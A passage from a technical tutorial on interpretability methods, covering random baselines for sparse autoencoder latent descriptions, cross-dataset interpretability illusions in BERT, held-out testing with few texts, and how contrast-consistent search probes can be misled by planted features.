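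In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector, and scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that a random network can score well because it still receives the same vector every time a word such as "papers" appears, and some trace of that vector survives in its activations. An autoencoder can then find a latent for "papers", and the description will correctly predict when that latent is active. The description is true of the latent, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned.

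Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, and some of these more varied latents still had good descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show anything extra that autoencoders find in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra.

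Results from smaller models are less worrying. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer networks found a clear difference between trained and random versions, and the random versions of their own smallest models also scored relatively low. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. This explanation seems plausible, because a description of a single word can easily score well when the inactive texts are random.

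In a second kind of baseline, the language model is trained but part of the autoencoder is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started the latents' directions at random and kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction during training. They had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents and test each description on 50 active and 50 random texts. The descriptions' average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type.

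This result is weaker than it appears. Detection depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and Korznikov and colleagues let it train freely. They constrained only the latents' decoder directions, and only loosely. If r is a random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the vector 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the constraint. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to r, so a latent could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept's direction. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder vectors at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

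The experiment shows that a good description score is poor evidence about the decoder direction, which is the one researchers usually add to activations when steering. A good score also doesn't reliably predict what steering will do.

Scores can still be useful for comparing models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model designed to keep most of its units inactive scored 0.866 on a test with 20 texts per unit, while an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that some measures based on human annotations clearly separate trained from untrained autoencoders. Researchers should therefore compare scores with a baseline that suits the claim. For a principal component, a researcher could describe several random directions in the same way and check whether those descriptions score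 as well.

### Agreement among several models

Since nobody knows the correct description of a latent, some researchers look for agreement among several descriptions. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this for 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each describe every latent. The tool splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and shows how many of the models contributed to each group. Each description also has scores for fuzzing, detection, and similarity in meaning to the texts.

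People use this evidence to assign latents to five categories. They first look for pairs of latents that divide a concept arbitrarily, then decide whether the descriptions of the remaining latents are adequate, and finally look for the cause of any failure. A classifier learns from their decisions and categorises the latents they haven't inspected. Three researchers with interpretability experience each tried the tool for about two hours. The table gives the lowest and highest of their final counts for each category.

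| Category | Meaning | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept without a clear boundary | 18–57 |
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the pattern in the active texts | 7,319–8,403 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The descriptions leave out a topic, domain or tone | 243–731 |
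| Noisy activation | The active texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |

In one case of incoherent splitting, a latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The descriptions were accurate, and one of the experts noticed the problem only when comparing the two sets of texts.

The numbers in the table are rough because each expert directly assigned only 85 to 106 latents to a final category, and the classifier assigned the rest. As a check, one of the tool's designers categorised 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim, Lee and colleagues scored the experts' and the classifier's decisions against these labels using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the five results. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23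 to 0.29. Those 233 latents were harder than average for the classifier, so it may have done better on the rest.

An automatic method that used only the scores and a measure of similarity between latents had a macro-F1 of 0.36. It classified 58% of the noisy latents as "well explained". But it counted an average score above 0.35 as adequate, even though guessing would give about 0.5, so these results don't show how well the scores would work with a stricter cutoff.

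Agreement among language models is some evidence for a description, but their errors aren't independent. Suppose three models each describe 20% of latents wrongly. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only 0.8% of latents. If half of each model's errors come from examples that mislead all three, they will be wrong together on at least 10%. The models have also learned from similar text and may share habits, such as preferring to describe a topic rather than a spelling pattern. Adding more models doesn't remove these shared errors.

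The scorers in this tool are even less independent, because Llama does all the fuzzing and detection, including for its own descriptions. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that asking Llama to classify texts rather than judge quality reduces any bias toward its own descriptions. This is reasonable, but Llama could still make the same mistake when describing and when scoring. Paulo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection scores, so the tool's three scores are not three independent pieces of evidence.

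People can also adopt the models' mistakes. One of the three experts read the groups of matching phrases before the texts, and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two formed their own ideas from the texts first and didn't have this problem. The designer who produced the reference categories also consulted Claude's reasons, so those categories aren't independent of language models either.

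Agreement between describers is more informative when each sees a different set of texts, so that one misleading set doesn't affect them all. It also helps to have two models from different companies score each other's descriptions, as Qwen and Mistral models do in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and to have a person write a description before reading the models' versions.

### Testing with a few dozen texts

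A researcher with only 36 texts has to divide them carefully. For a principal component, the researcher should set aside the test texts before computing the component. Otherwise those texts help determine the direction, even if nobody reads them while writing the description. For a latent from an existing dictionary, it is enough to keep the test texts from whoever chooses and describes the latent.

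A sensible division is to hold back 12 texts and use the other 24. As with resampling, texts that share an author or document should stay on the same side of the division. The researcher computes the component and the average activation from the 24 texts, reads those texts in order of score, and writes a description of each end. A rival description is also worth writing down at this stage, such as "long" for a direction that seems to represent formality.

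The next step is to write new texts, leaving the 12 unread. About ten should fit the description, on subjects not found in the original sample, and another ten should be near misses. For "formal writing", the first group might include a formal complaint about a birthday cake, and the second might include a casual message about a court case. The same person or model should write both groups, at similar lengths, so that they don't differ in unintended ways. Someone who hasn't seen the projection scores should check that each text fits or doesn't fit as intended.

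The researcher then runs these texts through the model and computes their projection scores, using the direction and average from the original 24. If many of the fitting texts score low, either the description is too broad or the direction misses part of the concept. Tian and colleagues' method can help distinguish these cases. The researcher gives a writer the high-scoring texts without the description and asks for more like them. If these new texts score high while those written from the description do not, the problem is probably in the description. If both sets score low, the direction may be picking out something peculiar to the original texts. If near misses score high, the description may be too narrow or may name the wrong property.

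New texts take little effort to write, so the researcher can revise the description and test it again. Each revision needs a fresh set, because the old texts helped to shape the description. The researcher should not read the 12 real texts until the description is final. They are necessary because invented texts may be unusually clear examples, or may share a style that real texts don't have.

For the final test, a reader who hasn't seen the scores picks the six of the 12 held-back texts that best fit the description, and the researcher compares them with the six that score highest. A reader who guessed would get all six right once in 924 tries and at least five right 4% of the time, so one mistake is acceptable. With only eight texts held back, a reader who guessed would get at least three of the top four right 24% of the time, so only a perfect result would be convincing.

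Another reader should do the same with the rival description. If "long" picks out the top six as well as "formal" does, the test hasn't distinguished them. A third reader could use a description of some other component to show how well an irrelevant description does on the same texts. If the final description fails, the researcher can revise it, but testing the new version properly requires real texts that nobody has used yet.

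## Testing a description on other datasets

Held-back texts from the original collection can't show whether a description works outside it. A direction that ranks emails by formality might rank novels by how much dialogue they contain. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that such changes are common. They studied sentence activations from the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Each activation has 768 numbers.

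### One neuron in several datasets

The first example was neuron 221. A neuron here is one entry of the activation, so its direction has a 1 in that entry and 0 everywhere else, and a text's projection score is the value of that entry. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the highest-scoring ones were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the highest-scoring ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of online novels, the highest-scoring passages described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

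Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether neuron 221 was unusual by adding a second sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences, and picking other neurons at random. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

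| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest scores on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The high-scoring sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. A random direction gives every property some weight, so the properties that vary most in the corpus largely determine the ranking. If length has ten times the variance of tone and the two are uncorrelated, a direction that weights them equally gets 91% of its variance from length.

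Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. This figure is rough, and it is unclear how many neurons it covers because the published counts include only one set of sentences per neuron. Two halves of a single corpus might also have produced different patterns for the same neuron, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### Why the pattern depends on the dataset

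One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that the corpora occupy separate regions of activation space. They trained a linear classifier that identified a sentence's corpus from its activation with high accuracy. The top sentences from each corpus therefore come from different regions, and we have no particular reason to expect them to resemble one another. For a given neuron and pair of corpora, the ranges of the top ten scores overlapped only 38% of the time. Pooling the corpora could easily hide the problem, because the top ten sentences in the pool might all come from one corpus.

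Separate regions don't explain why each corpus has a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues think it has one because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. A few neighbouring sentences at the edge of the cloud of activations will then share a topic, even if the direction doesn't track that topic anywhere else. To test this, they measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. Their locality score is 1 if the two sets of similarities have the same distribution and 0 if the distributions don't overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004).

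The difference is in the predicted direction, but both values are close to zero. The top sentences were mostly farther apart than nearest neighbours are, so the paper's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local similarity seems too strong.

A few unusual sentences also had a large influence. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places for the 768 neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Several neurons had their highest scores on sentences with nested quotation marks, which also surround the song titles in the examples for neuron 221. The changes in meaning persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the questions, so outliers don't fully explain them. It is still worth checking whether a direction's top texts are also the top texts for unrelated directions.

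The remaining cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets while another found 23 in 40, though some of this gap may be because they read different sets. Better evidence comes from the sets of random sentences, where annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 individual judgments. Someone working alone to describe directions should therefore expect to find a pattern in about a third of meaningless sets.

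### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common as we move along its direction, wherever we start. A dataset-level concept has a direction that is meaningful only in the region one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar texts, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

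The next table gives invented figures for the share of texts that mention the law in each fifth of each dataset, with texts sorted by projection score.

| Type of concept | Dataset | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Emails | 2% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| Global | Novels | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Dataset-level | Emails | 2% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 12% |
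| Dataset-level | Novels | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Local | Emails | 1% | 1% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Local | Novels | 2% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

If a local cluster happened to lie at the top of the ranking, all ten top texts might come from it, and a reader would mistake its concept for a global one. A reader could also miss global concepts if a direction mixes ten of them, because the top ten texts might include one example of each and show no clear pattern.

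Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked for global concepts without relying on the top ten, using words as stand-ins for concepts. They took 915 words and punctuation marks that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they divided each corpus into fifths by score and checked whether each word's count rose at every step or fell at every step. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the score on neuron 275 increased. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall at every step with probability 2/5! = 1/60, or 1.7%.

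Between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs changed steadily within a single corpus, 7% to 11% did so in two corpora at once, 3% to 4% in three, and 1.9% in all four. Most steady trends therefore appeared in only some of the corpora.

The 1.9% is well above chance, because the 1.7% is the chance rate for only one corpus. For all four, random ordering would give (1/60)⁴, or about one pair in 13 million. For a stricter comparison, we can keep the rates found in each corpus and assume that the corpora are independent. We would then expect 0.27 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.28 ≈ 0.5% of pairs to change steadily in all four, and only an eighth of those, about 0.06% of all pairs, to change in the same direction every time. In fact, 0.8% rose in all four corpora and another 0.8% fell in all four, about 25 times as many as expected. On average, each neuron had a consistent trend for about 15 of the 915 words.

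This is good evidence that some directions track the same thing across corpora, but it doesn't show that we can say what they track. The words with the most steady trends included "can", "is", "are" and "was", along with the quotation mark. Trends are easier to detect for common words because their counts are less noisy. Long sentences also contain more of most words, so a neuron that tracked only length could produce many of these trends.

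### One concept from two datasets

Directions found with labels also depend on the dataset. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a model that classifies photographs by type of scene. They computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", once from each of two labelled probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, which are image collections used to examine a model rather than to train it. Given one image with the concept and one without, the vectors ranked the image with the concept higher 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only about 0.08. The highest cosine was 0.27, for "ceiling".

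Sampling error lowers such cosines, though probably not this much. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 for its vectors, which limits the cosine any comparison can reach. We can correct for this by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.70, a cosine of 0.08 becomes 0.11. Even reliabilities of 0.2 would raise it only to 0.4, still far from a match.

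Two useful vectors for one concept can be perpendicular because each also reflects a confound in its own dataset. Suppose formal emails are longer than informal ones, and the average difference between them is (2, 2) in tone and length. In a set of forum posts, the formal ones are shorter, and the difference is (2, −2). Each vector can separate the texts in its own dataset, but their dot product is 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0, so neither would separate the texts in the other. Their sum is (4, 0), which differs from zero only in tone. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a common representation of the concept in the model, and combining datasets with opposite confounds may recover it.

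Ramaswamy and colleagues also named 123 of the model's neurons by finding the label in each collection that best matched each neuron's activity. About half of the neurons received very different names between the two collections (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" in one and "horse" in the other. The collections differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and the Pascal bedrooms often have a person or an animal on the bed.

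One study of image models recommends choosing a probe dataset similar to the model's training data. To measure the mismatch, the researchers retrained the model's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original model's predictions. The retrained model matched those predictions for 76% of the ADE20k images and 64% of the Pascal images, which gives a rough ceiling for any explanation learned from those images. The advice is harder to follow for a language model because its training text is very broad. There, it seems more practical to match the dataset to the texts the claim is about.

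### Later models and sparse autoencoders

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) avoid the problem better than the BERT study did. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, they studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, identified from the models' weights. When such a neuron is highly active, the model usually predicts one particular word, such as "as". They argue that these neurons probably behave more consistently than the ones in BERT. They also took their prompts from The Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of 50 sets of top prompts drew on at least two of its component datasets, and 37 drew on three to five.

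The argument from weights is more convincing, because the word a neuron promotes doesn't depend on which texts a researcher reads. What activates the neuron can still vary, however. Neo and colleagues found attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that activated the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The variety of the prompts is weaker evidence, because texts from several sources can appear in the top twenty even if the neuron doesn't mean the same thing in each. Neo and colleagues note that the illusion could return if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

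In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that the description of a sparse autoencoder latent should make sense on a diverse dataset, including artificial examples written to test it. For a few latents, they wrote rules to recognise the supposed property automatically, so they could check millions of tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. That share ranged from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. A rule like this is an excellent test when the property is easy to define, but there is no such rule for a property like "formal".

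Bricken and colleagues also found a very similar latent in a second model with different random starting values. The activations of the two latents had a correlation of 0.91, so the latent wasn't an accident of one training run. But both models had learned from the same data, so this comparison isn't a test across datasets.

Latents can also be specific to a context. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. Some of McCann's "plural nouns" latents were active only in algebra, which someone who read only algebra textbooks could not notice. A dictionary also depends on the text it was trained on, as the earlier comparison of web and chat dictionaries showed.

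Autoencoders can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy dataset in which concept 1 occurs with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concept 1 never occurs with concept 3. Even an autoencoder trained with the correct latent values failed on activations that combined concepts 1 and 3, while a method that solved for the latents separately for each activation succeeded. A latent can also stay inactive on unfamiliar data and still detect its concept poorly. In experiments on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that few false alarms on new images could accompany much worse detection of the concept on familiar ones.

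Random baselines still perform worryingly well. Korznikov and colleagues tested how accurately the single best latent in a dictionary could identify labelled concepts such as a text's language or sentiment. In one comparison, accuracy was 0.70 for ordinary latents and 0.65 for latents with random encoder directions, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among so many latents, some will match a concept by chance, which probably explains much of the random latents' accuracy.

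In chat models, the meaning of a direction can change within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. It worked well on new questions, but after a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the classifier scored incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. The direction may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

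Lampinen and colleagues then included opposite-day examples in the training data, which should have removed this ambiguity. The new direction still reversed on questions related to the conversation after a role-play in which the model talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, so a researcher who tested the direction only on general knowledge would have missed the reversal.

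The form of a question can matter as much as its subject. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compute vectors for tasks such as giving a word's opposite. The vectors for open-ended questions grouped by concept, even across two languages, but those for multiple-choice questions all grouped together regardless of concept.

Perhaps no collection of real text shows what a neuron represents. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised artificial inputs to activate 924 neurons in BERT. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3, or about 3% as much, for the real word that activated each neuron most. But the artificial inputs weren't close to any real word, so they may reveal little about how BERT processes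 language. The range of activations that real texts produce seems more relevant for describing how texts differ.

### Comparing descriptions across datasets

Suppose a researcher has thirty customer emails and a direction that seems to represent formality. Thirty unlabeled forum posts and thirty unlabeled news articles would make a reasonable test. The datasets should be the same size, because the top ten texts from a larger collection are usually more extreme. With chat transcripts, early and late turns can serve as separate datasets.

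The researcher should first train a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from based on its activations, using twenty texts from each dataset for training and the other ten for testing. If the classifier can't identify the source of the test texts, the datasets are probably too similar for agreement between them to be strong evidence for the description. The researcher should also check whether the direction itself separates the datasets. If nearly every article scores above nearly every post, the direction may partly represent the source.

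The researcher then ranks each dataset separately along the original direction, without recomputing it. A different reader describes the two ends of each ranking, without seeing the other readers' descriptions. The readers should also receive rankings for several random directions and some sets of random texts, mixed in with the real ones. If readers often use "formal" to describe random directions, the word reflects how the texts vary more than it reflects the direction under study.

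Comparing descriptions by their wording is unreliable, because "formal" and "professional" may or may not refer to the same thing. Trying each description on the other datasets is a better test. A new reader could use the description based on the emails to pick the six best-fitting texts from twelve forum posts, then do the same with twelve articles. As in the earlier test with twelve texts, one mistake per dataset is acceptable. A reader who guessed would do that well in both datasets about 0.2% of the time.

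If the description also works on the other datasets, it is a reasonable candidate for a global concept, at least for these kinds of text. If it works only on the emails, the researcher can still claim that the direction ranks these emails by formality. Descriptions from different datasets may also suggest a broader one that covers them all. All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print as examples for neuron 221 contain a proper name, whether of a singer, a pilot or a fictional character. "Names" might therefore describe the neuron in all three corpora, but names are so common in Wikipedia and in novels that this could easily be a coincidence. Testing the idea would require comparing high- and low-scoring sentences from another dataset.

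## Planting a known feature to see what the method finds

In the tests on new texts and other datasets, nobody knows for certain what a direction represents. A researcher can partly get around this problem by adding a known feature to the texts, such as an extra word at the end of each, and checking whether the method finds that feature or the concept it was meant to find. The best-known experiments of this kind test contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels.

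### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a way to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false. The method is based on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" must be wrong.

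For each question, we write a contrast pair: x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻ is the same question followed by "No". We record the model's activation at the end of each text. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word, so we subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. This step is called normalisation. A probe then turns each normalised activation φ into a probability that the text is true:

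p(x) = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5 for both, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The final estimate of the probability of "yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

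Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. One model had already been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This result comes from a single model, because the others mostly weren't misled.

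### Why any yes/no property can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. Take any yes/no property of the questions, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two terms are

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

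confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Both terms are squares, so no probe can do better. The final estimate is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe answers "yes" to exactly those questions that have the property.

The table compares a perfect truth probe with one based on whether the question mentions an animal.

| Question | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Animal probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of each |
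|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is grass green? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

A truth probe that was slightly less sure, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would have a higher loss than the animal probe.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a symmetric confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. If a probe gives 0.8 and 0.3 for a pair, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no" but leaves the loss at 0.05. We can do this for any of the questions, so every possible set of answers can have the same loss.

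Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of these theorems. The theorems show that such classifiers exist, but a CCS probe has to calculate its probabilities from a single direction, and there may be no direction that produces the right ones. Even if there is, training may not find it.

### What changes with few questions

With few questions, a suitable direction nearly always exists, because a direction in thousands of dimensions can give so few activations almost any set of scores. Normalisation only requires the scores to add up to zero within each group, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts.

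Suppose ten of the thirty questions mention an animal. We could choose scores of 20 for the "Yes" texts of those ten questions and −10 for the "Yes" texts of the other twenty, with the opposite scores for the "No" texts. The "Yes" scores then add up to zero, and so do the "No" scores. With b = 0, the sigmoid turns these scores into probabilities within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, and the loss is nearly zero. The same method works for any property that some of the questions have and others lack, so a linear probe can fit any of the more than a billion ways to divide the thirty questions. With 4,096 dimensions, this remains possible up to about 2,000 questions, since each question has two activations.

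A small sample removes the limit only for the training questions. A low CCS loss on thirty training questions is therefore weak evidence that the direction tracks truth, as weak as a supervised probe's perfect score on its own training texts. We still don't know which of the many solutions training will find.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found signs of this kind of overfitting. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2. The trained probes often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false. Their final answers could still be right, because they tended to be more confident about the correct answer.

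Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that CCS often worked with very few contrast pairs, occasionally just one. Normalising a single pair by its own averages would reduce it to zero, so the averages presumably came from more questions. They also chose the prompt on which each model's own answers were most accurate, which requires labels. More importantly, almost any direction seems to do well on some datasets. Roger found that untrained random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of them.

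Part of that 75% comes from choosing the sign afterwards. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so researchers usually pick whichever end gives higher accuracy on the test questions. But with 400 test questions, this would raise the accuracy of pure guessing only to about 52%. In a reply to Roger, Burns argued that the success of random directions is further evidence that truth is prominent in these activations, and that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. This seems right, but it means that success with a few pairs may reflect an easy dataset more than a good method.

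Roger also trained 20 probes in succession, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and their accuracy fell only slightly. On one model, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Many directions evidently separate true from false answers on these datasets, so finding one doesn't identify a unique "truth direction".

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues planted features in three datasets to see what unsupervised methods find in practice. They tested CCS, PCA on the differences within contrast pairs, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. The models were Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

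In the simplest experiment, each contrast pair contained a film review followed by the claim that it was positive or negative. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed", with the same word on both texts in a pair. Without these words, all three methods identified the sentiment well in Chinchilla. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and k-means separated the pairs by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some perfectly, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

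Real datasets rarely contain anything as odd as a stray "Banana", so the next experiment planted a character's opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. In Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to know whether the probes would give the right answer or Alice's answer for a new text about a company. The feature was semantic rather than a word that varied between texts, though the prompt said outright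 that Alice would avoid "Company" in the next example.

The results varied considerably between models.

| Planted feature | Chinchilla | T5 | T5 trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Replaced sentiment in reviews; on topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answer and CCS varied with the seed | Similar for reviews; no method beat guessing on topics | More resistant, but CCS varied with the seed |
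| Alice's stated opinion | One mention was enough | One mention was enough | Took repeated mentions |
| Alice's implied opinion | Nearly half of CCS probes followed Alice on companies; PCA and k-means mostly didn't | CCS mostly separated companies from other topics, with or without Alice's opinion | Accuracy stayed high |

In T5, a probe trained with labels did well on the topics where every unsupervised method failed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was present but not prominent enough. This is plausible, but they tested the probe on its own training data, and with so many dimensions, a high score there is weak evidence.

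It is also unclear what the "Alice" probes learned. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word Alice uses for her opinion matches the last word of the text. If Alice says "positive", for example, the words match only in the text ending in "positive". A probe that gives high probabilities to matching words will therefore predict Alice's opinion perfectly without representing anybody's beliefs. A researcher could separate these explanations by having Alice say that she loved or hated the film, so that her opinion never repeats the last word.

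*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the experiments with other models and found weaker effects. In Mistral-7B, adding Alice's stated opinion reduced the accuracy of CCS on sentiment to 0.56, but only a few probes had learned her opinion. Her opinion was a clearer distraction in other models, though less so than in the original experiments. The implied-opinion result did not replicate in any of three models. The general problem seems real, but the outcome depends on the model as well as the feature.

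### Changing only the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change the result even when the experimenter plants nothing. Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and a third that gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with either set of instructions than with the plain prompt. The differences were less systematic in the T5 models.

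Farquhar and colleagues call these details irrelevant to the truth of the answers. Telling a model to avoid myths may clarify which kind of answer counts as true, but Laurito and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B on another dataset of true and false claims. Their supervised probe helps explain it.

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
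| PCA on differences | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the instructions probably didn't add much information about truth to the activations. Instead, they seem to have made the existing information easier for unsupervised methods to find. Someone who used only unsupervised methods with the plain prompt would have underestimated how well the model represented truth.

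### Why a planted word doesn't cancel out

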